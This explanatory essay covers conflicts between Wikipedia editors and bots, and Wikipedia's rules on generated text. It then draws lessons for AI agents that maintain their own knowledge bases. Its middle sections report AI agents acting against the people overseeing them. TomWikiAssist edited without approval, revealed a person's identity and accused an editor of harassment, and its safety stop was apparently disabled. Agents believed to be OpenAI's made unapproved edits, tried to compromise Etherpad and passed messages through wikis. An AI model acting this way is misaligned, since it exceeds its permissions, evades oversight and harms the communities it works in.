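The same problem would arise with a knowledge base that several agents maintain. Suppose two companies each have a knowledge base that keeps every old version of its entries and has two agents writing to it. In one month, each knowledge base receives 1,000 writes, 40 of which restore an earlier version of an entry, so both have the same number and rate of reverts.

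| | First store | Second store |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | 40 | 40 |
| Entries affected | 40 | 2 |
| Reverts per entry | 1 | 20 |
| Typical time from edit to revert | 90 days | 3 hours |
| Stated reason | "Service moved back to old server" | "Corrected from manual" or "Corrected from log" |

The first company moved 40 services to a new server, and one agent updated their addresses. Three months later, the company moved the services back, and the other agent restored the old addresses. Both edits were correct when they were made. In the second store, one agent takes two settings from the manual and the other takes them from a log, and they keep overwriting each other, so the answer users get about these settings depends on the time of day. At least one of the two sources must be wrong or out of date.

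Each of these signs can mislead on its own. Cyberbot II deleted a source under an edit summary that still described the edit as a rescue. Notices about locked pages can be added and removed on the same page for years without any dispute, and the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot was slow. Geiger and Halfaker therefore used speed and repetition to choose which cases to read, and anyone monitoring an agent's store could do the same.

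Reverts also reveal only the errors that someone tries to undo. If both agents accept the same false entry, neither will revert it, and a count of reverts will miss the error.

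## Why have Wikipedia's editors and bots come into conflict?

Bots mostly undid each other's work by accident, but people have objected to bots, sometimes even when a bot did exactly what its operator had promised. HagermanBot, which signed and dated other people's comments, is the clearest case.

### HagermanBot and the right to opt out

Editors had long added missing signatures by hand without much complaint. But they did this for only some comments, perhaps days later, whereas HagermanBot signed every unsigned comment immediately. Some editors found this embarrassing because the bot left them no time to add the signature themselves and its notice made them look like rule-breakers. Others did not want a bot to edit messages on their own user pages.

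An editor called Sensemaker ended comments with "-Sensemaker" and no time. The bot did not recognize this as a signature and added its notice, which Sensemaker usually removed. After this had happened about a dozen times, Sensemaker asked Hagerman how to make it stop. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes and soon changed the code. Then another editor, Fyslee, argued that readers need to know when each comment was written, and Hagerman changed the code back. Sensemaker protested in a comment with no signature, and the bot promptly added its notice to that comment too.

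In Geiger's account of the argument that followed, the bot's supporters said that signing was an established guideline and that the Bot Approvals Group had approved the task, so anyone who disliked it should get the guideline changed. The critics replied that guidelines are not mandatory, that a bot applying this one to every comment made it mandatory, and that Hagerman needed agreement for that change too. The critics had the better argument, since people can accept a norm partly because nobody enforces it strictly.

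On 6 December 2006, three days after the bot started work, an editor called Rich Farmbrough agreed with Hagerman about the guideline but suggested a compromise. The bot would leave alone the comments of users on a list, in keeping with the idea that "bots are better behaved than people". Hagerman accepted the next day. The bot already had two ways to skip a comment, but Hagerman had meant them for banners and other text that needed no signature, and had begged people not to use them to avoid signing.

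One critic wanted the bot to sign comments only for people who asked it to. That would have respected everyone's wishes, but people who forget to sign are unlikely to opt in. The opt-out list kept the bot useful and gave Hagerman an answer to the complaints that continued into January. Geiger found that offering the list worked better than citing the guideline or the bot's approval, because angry editors usually lost interest in the argument once they could opt out.

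Farmbrough soon extended the idea to other bots with the marker that keeps them off a page. This was prompted by a dispute over PocKleanBot, which its operator had started without approval. The bot left messages asking people to clean up articles they had edited. Bots that delivered newsletters caused similar complaints in 2007. The Bot Approvals Group began requiring these bots to let people opt out and each newsletter to explain how.

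Editors can be allowed to opt out of a bot that provides them with a service or changes only their own comments, but a bot that removes vandalism cannot offer an opt-out, because vandals would use it.

### PatruBOT and the cost of false alarms

*ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) describes a service of the same name that the Wikimedia Foundation ran for volunteers' programs. When a program queries the service about an edit, it returns an estimated probability that the edit is damaging. Whoever wrote the program decides how to use that estimate.

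Soon after ORES began scoring edits to the Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer built PatruBOT, which automatically reverted every new edit that scored above a threshold. Confused editors began asking the ORES team why ORES had rated their edits poorly. The team did not understand the complaints until someone told them about the bot. Its threshold was far too low, so it was reverting many good edits as damaging.

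Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more damage through. Halfaker and Geiger give test results for the English model that show how large the problem can be:

| | Model called it damaging | Model called it good |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits | 412 | 331 |
| Good edits | 713 | 17,989 |

The model wrongly flagged only 3.8% of the good edits. But there were 25 times as many good edits as damaging ones, so 63% of the edits it flagged were good. A bot that reverted every flagged edit would have undone 713 good edits to remove 412 damaging ones. PatruBOT used a different model, so its results may have been better or worse.

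The same error rate would be acceptable in a tool that only flags edits for people to check. With a threshold of about 0.3, the English model caught 75% of damaging edits and cut the number people had to review by 88%, although fewer than one in four flagged edits was damaging. Halfaker and Geiger calculate that checking a day's 290,000 edits to all Wikipedias would take 483 hours at ten edits a minute, or about 48 hours if a model filtered out 90% of them.

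A person checking flagged edits spends a few seconds on each false positive, but when a bot reverts the edits, the writer of a wrongly flagged one has to notice that it is gone, work out why, and object.

Automated checks can wrongly flag edits by new and unregistered editors more often than edits by others. After editors complained of bias, the ORES team ran an early model on a set of test edits, all labeled as the work of newcomers. The model flagged nearly every edit, and did the same when the edits were labeled as the work of unregistered editors. A newer type of model could still tell good edits from bad in both tests. Volunteers on the Italian Wikipedia sorted an ORES model's mistakes into groups and found that it was treating "ha", which means "has" in Italian, as laughter.

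Editors on the Spanish Wikipedia checked PatruBOT's reverts together on wiki pages and agreed that it was making too many mistakes, and an administrator blocked it. In 2018 SeroBOT took over the job with a higher threshold. It has since made about 2.4 million edits, more than any other account on the Spanish Wikipedia (Obregón and Candela, 2026, *Ediciones automáticas en Wikipedia en español*). The editors evidently accepted automatic reverts in principle but objected to PatruBOT's error rate.

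Besides the threshold, a change of model may have contributed. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy ORES filters to Spanish Wikipedia* (2016), a discussion among developers, one participant wrote that the bot seemed to produce more false positives after ORES replaced an older model. A new model can give the same edits different scores, so a threshold that suited the old model may be too low for the new one. Wikipedia's list of recent changes avoids this problem by requesting a new threshold whenever ORES updates a model.

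### How ClueBot NG limits its mistakes

ClueBot NG has removed vandalism from the English Wikipedia since 2010. Earlier bots looked for forbidden words and other warning signs, and according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, they caught only about 5–10% of vandalism. ClueBot NG instead learns from edits that people have labeled as vandalism or constructive.

It first counts how often each word and two-word phrase appears in the two kinds of edits. A word common in vandalism raises an edit's score, and one that vandals rarely use lowers it. A neural network combines these results with other statistics about the edit and produces a score between 0 and 1.

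A person decides what share of good edits the bot may wrongly revert, and a program finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. The program uses human-reviewed edits that were not part of the training. With a limit of 0.25%, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. The operators later lowered the limit to 0.1%, which reduced the share caught to about 40%.

Suppose that 4,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, roughly the share of damaging edits in the ORES test. The two settings would then give these results:

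| Limit | Vandalism removed | Good edits removed | Share of reverts that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 96 | 6% |
| 0.25% | 2,200 | 240 | 10% |

The looser limit removes 600 more acts of vandalism and 144 more good edits, a ratio of about four to one. Better software can improve this ratio, but people still have to decide whether to accept it. During the bot's trial in November 2010, an editor complained that it had reverted good-faith edits. One of its developers replied, in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), that editors generally considered a 0.25% false-positive rate acceptable if the bot removed over half of all vandalism.

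The real number of mistakes is lower than in the table because the bot applies a few more rules before reverting an edit. It does not revert editors who are on a list of trusted users or who have many edits and few warnings. These rules make sense, but the remaining mistakes then fall mostly on people with few edits. Newcomers benefit more from another rule, which stops the bot from reverting the same person more than once a day on most pages, so someone who repeats a good edit will usually get it through. Editors can also report a mistake to the bot's maintainers.

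In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) measured what ClueBot NG contributes by comparing its normal operation with four outages in the first half of 2011, each lasting days or weeks. Without the bot, the typical time before someone reverted an edit almost doubled. Editors also reverted a smaller share of edits during the outages, but they later reverted the ones they had missed.

During the outages, people and other programs could still do ClueBot NG's work, but much more slowly, so readers would have seen more vandalism. Nobody planned the outages as an experiment, but there were four, so one unusual week is less likely to explain the result. The comparison measures speed, so it doesn't show whether faster cleanup is worth losing the good edits that the bot removes.

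### Millions of short articles

Bots can also cause conflict by adding more content than people can maintain. In 2007 Sérgio Meira used a bot to fill the Wikipedia in Volapük, an invented language with perhaps 200 speakers. That Wikipedia grew from about 5,000 articles in June to more than 110,000 by November, most of them a few lines about towns in France, Italy and the United States. Meira hoped the sudden growth would attract people to learn the language and contribute.

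Chuck Smith, who founded the Wikipedia in Esperanto, another invented language, asked why Meira favored "quantity at the great expense of quality". In September another critic proposed closing the Volapük edition. Editors rejected this in November, and in January 2008 they rejected a proposal to delete all the bot's articles, but by 2022 most of those articles were gone. In December 2026 the edition still had about 59,000 articles and 47 active contributors, or roughly 1,250 articles per contributor.

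The dispute also changed how people compare Wikipedias. Meira introduced a ranking based on the length of articles on a fixed list of important subjects, so an edition cannot climb it by adding thousands of articles about villages.

Lsjbot worked on a much larger scale. Its operator, Sverker Johansson, used it to write articles in Swedish and two Philippine languages, Waray and Cebuano, about living things and places. In 2014 it was adding up to 10,000 articles a day, and by January 2019 it had created 9.5 million. About two thirds were in Cebuano, the native language of Johansson's wife. By early 2020 the Cebuano Wikipedia was the second largest, and Lsjbot had made about 24 million of its 29.5 million edits.

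Johansson argued that human writers also leave gaps, because young, white, male "nerds" write most articles and choose subjects that interest them. In a language with few volunteers, a river may have no article unless a bot writes one. Critics answered that the bot-written articles contained little information and lacked a human touch.

A more practical objection is that somebody has to maintain all these pages. At 10,000 new articles a day, reading each for one minute takes 167 hours, so 21 people would need to work full time just to look at them. Articles also need to be checked again later because they can go out of date, as the asteroid articles on the English Wikipedia did. Johansson stopped creating articles in Swedish because, he said, opinions there had shifted, and in Waray because editors could not agree about automatic articles.

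Obregón and Candela found that editors of the Spanish Wikipedia, by contrast, have kept automatic article creation limited and closely regulated, and that its bots mostly do maintenance. Bots are still 22 of the 25 accounts with the most edits, so a wiki can rely heavily on bots without letting them write most of its articles. The Spanish edition also has between 3,500 and 4,000 active editors a month to look after what bots produce, far more than the Volapük edition has.

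### Do reverts drive newcomers away?

The greatest harm from mistaken reverts may be that people stop contributing. As Wikipedia grew rapidly between 2005 and 2007, editors handled the many new edits by building tools that picked out suspicious ones and sent standard warnings. Halfaker and Geiger, summarizing earlier research including their own, write that these tools replaced a fairly welcoming process with an impersonal one and caused a steady decline in the number of editors.

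The evidence does not support blaming newcomers for the conflict. reframe[Tech], a project of the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports that Halfaker and Geiger found that the share of newcomers who edited in good faith stayed roughly constant, while reverts of newcomers' work rose rapidly. Many of these reverts came within seconds.

It is harder to tell how much of the decline the reverts caused. Newcomers whose edits get reverted may be less skilled or less committed than others, so some would have left anyway. Wikipedia's rules also became stricter. For example, new editors on the English Wikipedia can no longer create articles directly. This restriction is meant to save reviewers work, but it could discourage newcomers even if no one reverts their edits.

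The effect of bots is even harder to separate from that of other tools. Huggle, for instance, shows suspicious edits to a person, who decides whether to revert them. The German Wikipedia uses Huggle but does not let bots revert people's edits on their own, and it has also struggled to keep its editors. So a wiki can lose contributors without automatic reverts, though they may still do harm elsewhere. To a newcomer, a quick revert by a Huggle user may feel much the same as one by a bot. Halfaker and Geiger also found that Huggle users answered only 7% of the questions people asked about their reverts.

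ClueBot NG began running only in 2010, so it cannot have started the decline if the causes go back to 2005–2007. Simpler anti-vandalism bots were already running by 2006, however, so the timing does not rule them out as a cause.

The Wikimedia Foundation has since tried to make editing easier and more welcoming, with a simpler editing tool, mentoring and a way to thank people for good edits. According to reframe[Tech], the rapid loss of editors seems to have stopped. But Halfaker and Geiger wrote in 2020 that the quality-control process had hardly changed, so gentler reverting probably does not explain the improvement.

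The same kind of software can help editors treat newcomers better. People who patrol for vandalism told the ORES team that they wanted to respond differently to honest mistakes, so the team built one model to detect damage and another to predict whether the writer meant well. Sage Ross, who builds tools for students writing Wikipedia articles, has a program that uses ORES to estimate how a draft's quality rating would change with one more heading, picture or citation. The program then suggests the most useful addition to the student.

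### Would more accurate bots have avoided these disputes?

Greater accuracy would probably have saved PatruBOT, since editors accepted the more accurate SeroBOT. It would not have satisfied Sensemaker, who objected to the signature bot's correct signatures as well as its mistakes, and it would not have given the Volapük Wikipedia enough people to keep 110,000 articles up to date. ClueBot NG, by contrast, has stayed in use for years although everyone involved knows it will revert some good edits.

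Editors may accept an algorithm much more readily if they can choose whether to use it, as happened on the Dutch Wikipedia. When two editors there proposed a model that would grade articles, others objected that no algorithm could measure the qualities they cared about, and that a model made for English would not suit Dutch. An offer to train it on Dutch assessments won some support. Opinion shifted much more when editors learned that only people who wanted the grades would see them, even though this did not make the grades more accurate. They then approved a trial.

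Editors also differ in how much say they have over bots. The Spanish Wikipedia puts each request for bot status to a vote, but only editors with at least 500 edits and an account at least 180 days old can take part. This excludes newcomers, whose edits an anti-vandalism bot is most likely to revert by mistake. Since 2020, 61 people have voted on 24 requests, and 18 of those voters were current or former bot operators. Experienced editors did act against PatruBOT, but only after it had reverted many good edits.

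## What happened when language-model agents began editing wikis?

The bots in those disputes had fixed tasks that their operators could describe in advance. In early March 2026, a language-model agent with no such task began editing the English Wikipedia through an account called TomWikiAssist. The agent chose its own subjects and wrote whole articles about them.

### TomWikiAssist

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. He told a reporter that Wikipedia was missing "a bunch of important stuff" and that he thought the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it. According to the agent's blog, as summarized in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026), Jacobs told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and saved its changes without human approval.

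The agent used Claude, Anthropic's language model, and ran on OpenClaw, the framework whose manual Qing Claw turned into a wiki. It worked on AI safety and long-term forecasting. In a blog post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, it listed "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight" as articles it had written. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, calls "Long Bets" a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one.

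Volunteers review every new article on the English Wikipedia, and on 6 March they recognized the agent's writing as AI-generated. According to the news site ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed it first and contacted the account, and the agent immediately replied that it was an AI. It also posted a notice on its user page taking responsibility for checking the accuracy and sources of everything it added, although the bot policy assigns that responsibility to the operator.

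Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, then blocked the account because it was an unapproved bot. The agent wrote in a blog post on 12 March, "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair." The Bot Approvals Group would probably have rejected an application anyway, because "add what is missing" is too vague a task and writing articles depends too much on context.

The argument continued on the account's talk page, which blocked editors can usually still edit. Within a week Lebleu asked what the agent was for. It answered at length and named its supposed operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity, and the editors could not tell whether the name was correct or who was responsible for the disclosure.

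Before the block, an editor had silenced the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude. When an editor tried this again on the talk page, it failed, and that editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two attempts. Unlike a block, such a string works only if the operator does not disable it. After the failed attempt, the agent posted a complaint accusing the editor of insults and harassment, and it lost access to the talk page too.

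Jacobs called the block an overreaction. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as surprised by "how upset some people got", though he said he was trying to understand their feelings. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, so its blog posts are poor evidence of what it would do unprompted. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* quotes Lebleu as saying that editors "got pretty lucky with this one operating in the open".

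The only evidence that the agent's edits were accurate is its own claim, but The Wikipedian judged that the agent caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia.

### Would the bot rules catch a quieter agent?

Editors had been discussing AI agents since mid-February, in a thread that eventually drew more than 140 comments. Some argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents, whatever technology they used. Others replied that older bots caused concern mainly because they made many edits quickly, whereas an agent can work at a human pace. The Wikipedian writes that TomWikiAssist worked at a human pace, although the agent described itself as editing "at scale".

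The second group had identified the harder problem, which is that a rule can cover an agent without helping anyone find it. Volunteers caught TomWikiAssist because its prose looked generated and because it told the truth when they asked. An agent that wrote better and lied when asked would have given them neither clue.

On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, an account called HermeneuticMind that was making generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. Nobody seems to have established whether a person or an agent was behind it. An editor in the February thread had thought the distinction made no practical difference, since volunteers would treat an agent and a person imitating one the same way. They can block either one, but they would still need to find an agent's operator to stop it from returning under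 another name.

### The rules on generated text

Meanwhile, editors had been tightening a separate set of rules that govern the text itself and apply to people as well as agents. The table shows the main changes on the English Wikipedia.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Administrators may delete obviously generated articles without the usual discussion |
| 24 November 2025 | Editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch |
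| 5 December 2025 | An automatic filter begins looking for possible generated text |
| 20 March 2026 | Editors may not use language models to write or rewrite article content, with two exceptions |
| 16 September 2026 | A filter begins looking for citations that may come from an AI system |
| 24 September 2026 | The visual editor warns people who paste text that carries traces of a major chatbot |

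The August rule saves time. An ordinary deletion discussion lasts about a week, while a model can produce an article in seconds. The rule works best on carelessly produced articles, such as those that still contain a chatbot's reply to its user.

By October 2025, edits by accounts that administrators had blocked for using language models were doubling about every 100 days, according to a graph in The Signpost (2025). At that rate, the number would grow about twelvefold in a year. Stricter enforcement could account for some of the growth, because the graph counts only accounts that somebody caught.

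The November guideline covered only new articles, so it applied to "Long Bets" but not to an agent's changes to existing pages (Willison, 2025). *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that many editors regarded it as a placeholder. Lebleu proposed the replacement with help from a group of volunteers who clean up generated text. The community had been too divided to adopt earlier proposals of this kind, but Lebleu said that "holdouts of cautious optimism" were turning to worry (quoted in Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*). Administrators were also receiving more and more reports about generated text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The proposal passed 40 to 2.

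The first exception lets editors ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing, provided that they review them and the model adds no content. Adair's report of 23 March quotes this exception as allowing "refinements". Four days later, the text in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only the narrower "basic copyedits". The guideline also warns that a model may go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text. An agent can make the same mistake when it rewrites its own notes.

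The second exception is for translating articles from other language editions. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the editor must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation, remove anything the model invented, and check the original article's sources. Checking the sources can take longer than correcting the translation.

Administrators blocked TomWikiAssist about two weeks before the March guideline existed, but the agent had already broken the bot policy and the November guideline. The March guideline and the bot policy cover different things. A person who pastes in a generated paragraph breaks the guideline without running a bot, while the operator of an agent that only repairs links needs approval under the bot policy even though the agent writes no article text.

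David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that the new guideline was not strict enough, while another, Barkeep49, liked that it still recognized some uses for language models. The guideline applies only to the English edition. A spokesperson for the Wikimedia Foundation told Gizmodo that volunteers, not the Foundation, set editorial policy, and that other editions were still discussing the subject.

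The filters and the paste warning help volunteers find generated text, but they do not change what the guideline permits. The paste warning is aimed at people who copy from a chatbot rather than at agents.

### The Foundation's search for OpenAI's agents

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved agents on its sites. It had begun its search after reports that OpenAI's agents were breaking into other online services. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, described three kinds of activity, and Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes her description at length.

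Agents had edited several of the Foundation's wikis. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, where editors can practice. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation believes the agents meant to misuse the tool. Nobody had sought bot approval for any of these edits.

Agents had also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking service that the Foundation hosts. Other agents had used it to keep notes on their tasks. Agents had also sent millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages. This traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May.

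Some press reports go further than the Foundation's statement. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, writes that the agents' edits to Wikipedia pages "were not published". The Foundation said that the agents did make the edits, but not on pages that general readers see. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, presents OpenAI's responsibility as established, whereas the Foundation wrote that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents.

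OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the Foundation to analyze the activity, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). In the quoted reply, he neither confirmed nor disputed that the agents were OpenAI's. The Foundation's explanation for the edits to the citation tool is also an inference, and the cause of the outage remains uncertain.

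The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its data or used its systems to coordinate, and it did not report any false statements in articles. But it had concentrated on agents operated by OpenAI, so its results are weak evidence about other companies' agents. The Foundation runs the servers and employs security staff, yet it stressed how difficult it was to investigate the activity and work out who was responsible, which would be much harder for a small wiki.

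Deckelmann asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify, so that owners can choose how the agents use their services. The bot policy already has much the same rule for operators. This works for people who want permission, but volunteers have to identify any agent that never applies. If many agents edit through ordinary accounts, volunteers may have to do this one account at a time.

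Agents read each other's writing on a largely dormant German programming wiki, where OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used wikis as message boards, Satter reported for Reuters.

### A tool that Korean editors built for themselves

An editor of the Korean Wikipedia built WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate and draft articles, with funding and support from the association Wikimedia Korea. A person chooses each article, sees the result and decides whether to publish it, so WikiVault is not an agent of the kind described so far. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the tool's first nine or ten months through interviews with ten users and the Korean Wikipedia's public records.

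The Korean Wikipedia needed help more than the English one. A longtime editor told the researchers that it had about 10% as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5% as many active contributors, or four times as many articles per contributor. Korean-language sources are also relatively scarce, so translation is an important way to add articles. But ordinary translation programs and chatbots often mishandled Wikipedia's markup for links, citations and templates.

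WikiVault first tidies the English text and looks up the Korean counterparts of its links and templates. The model then translates the article, and the program repairs any remaining faults in the markup. The editor sees the English and Korean versions side by side, can change either, and publishes the Korean one. In a second mode, the editor describes a subject, and WikiVault searches Google for sources and writes a short draft with citations. The English guideline would allow the translation mode under its conditions for translation, but not the drafting mode.

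The designers added three safeguards:

- A notice tells users that they must review the translation, because editors testing the tool had insisted that each user answer for the result.
- Every edit made with the tool carries a visible tag in the page history.
- Editors have to switch the tool on in their settings. This was a deliberate hurdle, because the designers feared that people would create many articles quickly and leave others to clean up.

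They did not ask the whole community beforehand. Korean Wikipedia did not require prior approval for such a tool, and one participant expected that announcing it early would start an "exhausting and unproductive" argument about AI in general. They preferred to release it and withdraw it if people reacted badly. This gave editors something concrete to judge, but most of them had no say until the tool was in use.

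### What WikiVault changed

Only 55 of the period's editors, about one in 900, used WikiVault. The table shows their share of the work.

| | All of Korean Wikipedia | With WikiVault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pages | 68,642 | 7,607 | 11.1% |
| Edits | 1,513,717 | 9,566 | 0.63% |
| Text added, in millions of bytes | 814 | 220 | 27.0% |

On average, an edit with WikiVault added about 23,000 bytes, compared with about 400 for other edits. The 55 users created an average of 138 articles each, and together they created about 25 a day. If checking one article against its sources takes an hour, checking each day's articles takes about 25 hours.

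Articles did begin to appear faster than editors could review them. Song and colleagues found that editors shifted their attention toward checking and maintaining the new articles. Volunteers organized extra reviews and eventually limited how people could use the tool. The designers had foreseen this problem, but their hurdle limited the number of users, not how much each could produce. Most users were experienced editors, so a lack of skill does not explain the backlog.

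Editors could choose whether to use WikiVault, much as Dutch editors could choose whether to see automatic grades for articles. But opting out of WikiVault protected editors less, because they still had to review its articles or leave the job to others.

Song and colleagues paired 4,360 articles created using WikiVault with others created in the same week on the same broad topic, all of which had an English counterpart. They followed each pair for 12 weeks. They also compared 1,767 older articles that received a WikiVault edit with similar ones that did not, from four weeks before the edit to four weeks after. The articles made with WikiVault were substantially longer and drew more readers.

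The tool probably did make articles longer, since it can translate a whole article at once. The larger readership is harder to interpret, because editors may have picked more popular subjects to translate, and new articles have no earlier page views to check this against. The researchers measured length, page views, later edits and removals of text, none of which measures how many statements were false. One researcher belongs to Wikimedia Korea, and one, possibly the same person, joined the team after being interviewed as a participant. The team checked the interviewed researcher's account against other interviews and the edit records, and that researcher did not analyze their own interview.

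Translation also brought in English editors' decisions about what to include and how to present it. Some Korean editors responded by adapting the imported articles and spending more time on Korean subjects that the tool could not easily cover. The Korean translation will probably also repeat any errors in the English article, and correcting the English page later will not change the Korean one. A person or an agent that finds the same claim in both may then count the copy as independent evidence.

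According to Song and colleagues, the Korean community was able to adjust because people accepted the tool as the community's own, its use had limits, and everyone could see where editors had used it. The tag that marks these edits seems particularly useful. Korean reviewers can list every edit made with WikiVault, while reviewers on the English Wikipedia often have to guess from the prose whether a model wrote an article. However, the tag does not show whether the editor checked the text before publishing it, and it does not cover edits made with an ordinary chatbot.

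## Which of Wikipedia's safeguards carry over to an agent's own knowledge base?

Volunteers who review new articles caught TomWikiAssist. An agent's own knowledge base usually has no such reviewers, so software and written rules carry over more easily than safeguards that depend on a crowd.

| | English Wikipedia | An agent's own knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Many people, plus bots with permission for particular tasks | One agent, or several that may run on the same model |
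| Who reviews | Volunteers, who choose what to check | The same agent, and sometimes its user |
| Who reads | The public, including people who know the subject | The agent, and a user who mostly sees its answers |
| How fast entries arrive | Bots should stay below 20 edits a minute without special approval | No usual limit, and one new source may change 10 to 15 pages |
| What a mistake costs | Readers believe it, and other publications may repeat it | The agent may act on it and write more entries from it |

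The most serious difference is the harm a mistake can do. A false sentence on Wikipedia does harm when a reader believes it, and the reader may know better. An agent that looks after servers can run a command based on a false entry before any person has seen it. But the owner of a private knowledge base can change a rule in a minute, while Wikipedia's editors argued for months over generated text. If the agent has kept its raw layer, the owner can even delete the whole wiki and have the agent rebuild it.

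### Why Wikipedia may not cite itself

As of April 2024, Wikipedia's verifiability policy did not let editors use a Wikipedia article in any language as a source for another article. It also ruled out websites that copied Wikipedia and publications that relied on it. An editor who found a useful claim in another article had to confirm that the sources cited there supported it, then cite them directly. Whoever added or restored a claim had the burden of proof.

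A case from February 2009 shows what the rule is for. Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, then Germany's new economics minister, has many first names, and an unknown prankster added "Wilhelm" to them in his Wikipedia article, according to The Irish Times' *German political names take long and short routes to power*. Several news outlets printed the false name. Spiegel Online later admitted that its writer had checked the name only against Wikipedia, although the news agency DPA had sent the correct one, according to The Local. Someone corrected the Wikipedia article, but "Wilhelm" was later added back with one of the press stories as its source, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009).

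The false name now had a proper citation, and nobody could see the problem without asking where the journalist had found the name. Editors soon restored the right one, probably because many people were looking and a minister's name is easy to check. In 2008, a teenager invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati on Wikipedia. That name also gained a newspaper citation, and it lasted six years.

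Under the same rule, an agent could use its notes to find a source but not to support a claim. Before writing a new entry from an old one, it would have to open the original document and cite that. Every entry would then be based directly on an original document, however many entries the agent had read to find it. Write-back would save the agent less work when it writes entries, but it could still answer routine questions from its pages.

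Wikipedia's ban on citing publications that rely on Wikipedia is harder to apply to an agent's knowledge base. Suppose an agent reads in an email that a supplier's contract ends on 30 June and saves the date. A colleague copies the agent's answer into a slide deck, and a month later the agent adds the deck to its raw layer. The agent now has two documents with the same date, but the deck adds no evidence because its date came from the agent's own answer.

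Counting a copy as independent evidence can make the agent much too confident. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the date is as likely to be wrong as right, and an independent document would give this date 90% of the time if it is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. The email raises the probability to 90%, and a second independent document would raise it to about 99%. Because the slides are a copy, the probability should stay at 90%. The agent can partly check for copying by comparing when the claim entered the store with when the slides were created. If the claim was there first, the slides may have come from the agent. They may also be independent, so the agent should ask about their source rather than reject them for being newer.

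Wikipedia's sourcing rules seem to need two adjustments for agents. First, an agent needs to cite its own logs as evidence of what it did, much as Wikipedia lets articles about Wikipedia cite Wikipedia. A log can show that an installation failed on Tuesday, but it cannot support the lesson that the package never installs. Second, Wikipedia forbids editors to combine sources into a new conclusion, but getting such conclusions is one of the main reasons people have agents write wikis. An owner who wants them could allow them if the agent marks each as its own inference and cites the documents behind it.

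### What carries over readily

A full edit history is easy to keep, since a wiki like Karpathy's is already a folder under version control. The agent's software can also record every entry that was in the model's input when it wrote a new one, whereas Wikipedia's page histories do not show what an editor had been reading.

Reversal is just as easy, because one command restores an old version of a page. But the command restores only that page, and doesn't recall an email the agent sent while the page was wrong.

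Permission for a single task may work even better for agents than for bots. The Bot Approvals Group largely relies on the operator to keep a bot to its approved task, but the owner of a knowledge base can give an agent a tool that writes to only one folder. An agent that updates server addresses then cannot change the pages on contracts. The owner still has to define the task narrowly, because "keep the wiki useful" would protect the knowledge base about as little as "add what is missing" protected Wikipedia.

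Naming an operator takes no extra work in a personal wiki, where the user already has the job. In a company, several departments may share one store and each assume that another is looking after it. The named operator should be a person, because nobody can hold an agent to a promise of accuracy like TomWikiAssist's once its operator has given it new instructions.

### Do simple bots tell us anything about language models?

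Wikipedia's experience is mostly with simple programs, which is a good reason to doubt that it applies to agents. A bot that repairs double redirects does the same thing every time, so its mistakes form a pattern and the operator can fix them all with one change to the code. A language model can make the same mistake in many wordings, invent a source for it, and behave differently when its input changes. Wikipedia also keeps unsupervised bots away from most changes that depend on context, which is the kind people want agents to make. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent will be wrong.

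Defenders of the comparison can reply that approval and reversal apply to an edit no matter who or what made it. Restoring the earlier version removes a false sentence whether a bot, a language model or a person wrote it. Administrators blocked TomWikiAssist as an unapproved bot, under a policy dating from 2002. Not all the bots were simple, either. ClueBot NG uses a neural network, and PatruBOT acted on a trained model's scores.

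This reply is convincing for reversal and for limits on where an agent may write, but weaker for approval. Fifty good edits in a trial help predict the next thousand if the program and the work stay the same, but an agent's owner may switch models overnight. It makes more sense to approve an agent's permissions once and then check its entries as they arrive. Reversal also depends on somebody noticing the error, and an error in a fluent sentence with a plausible citation is harder to notice than a broken link.

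### What a private store lacks

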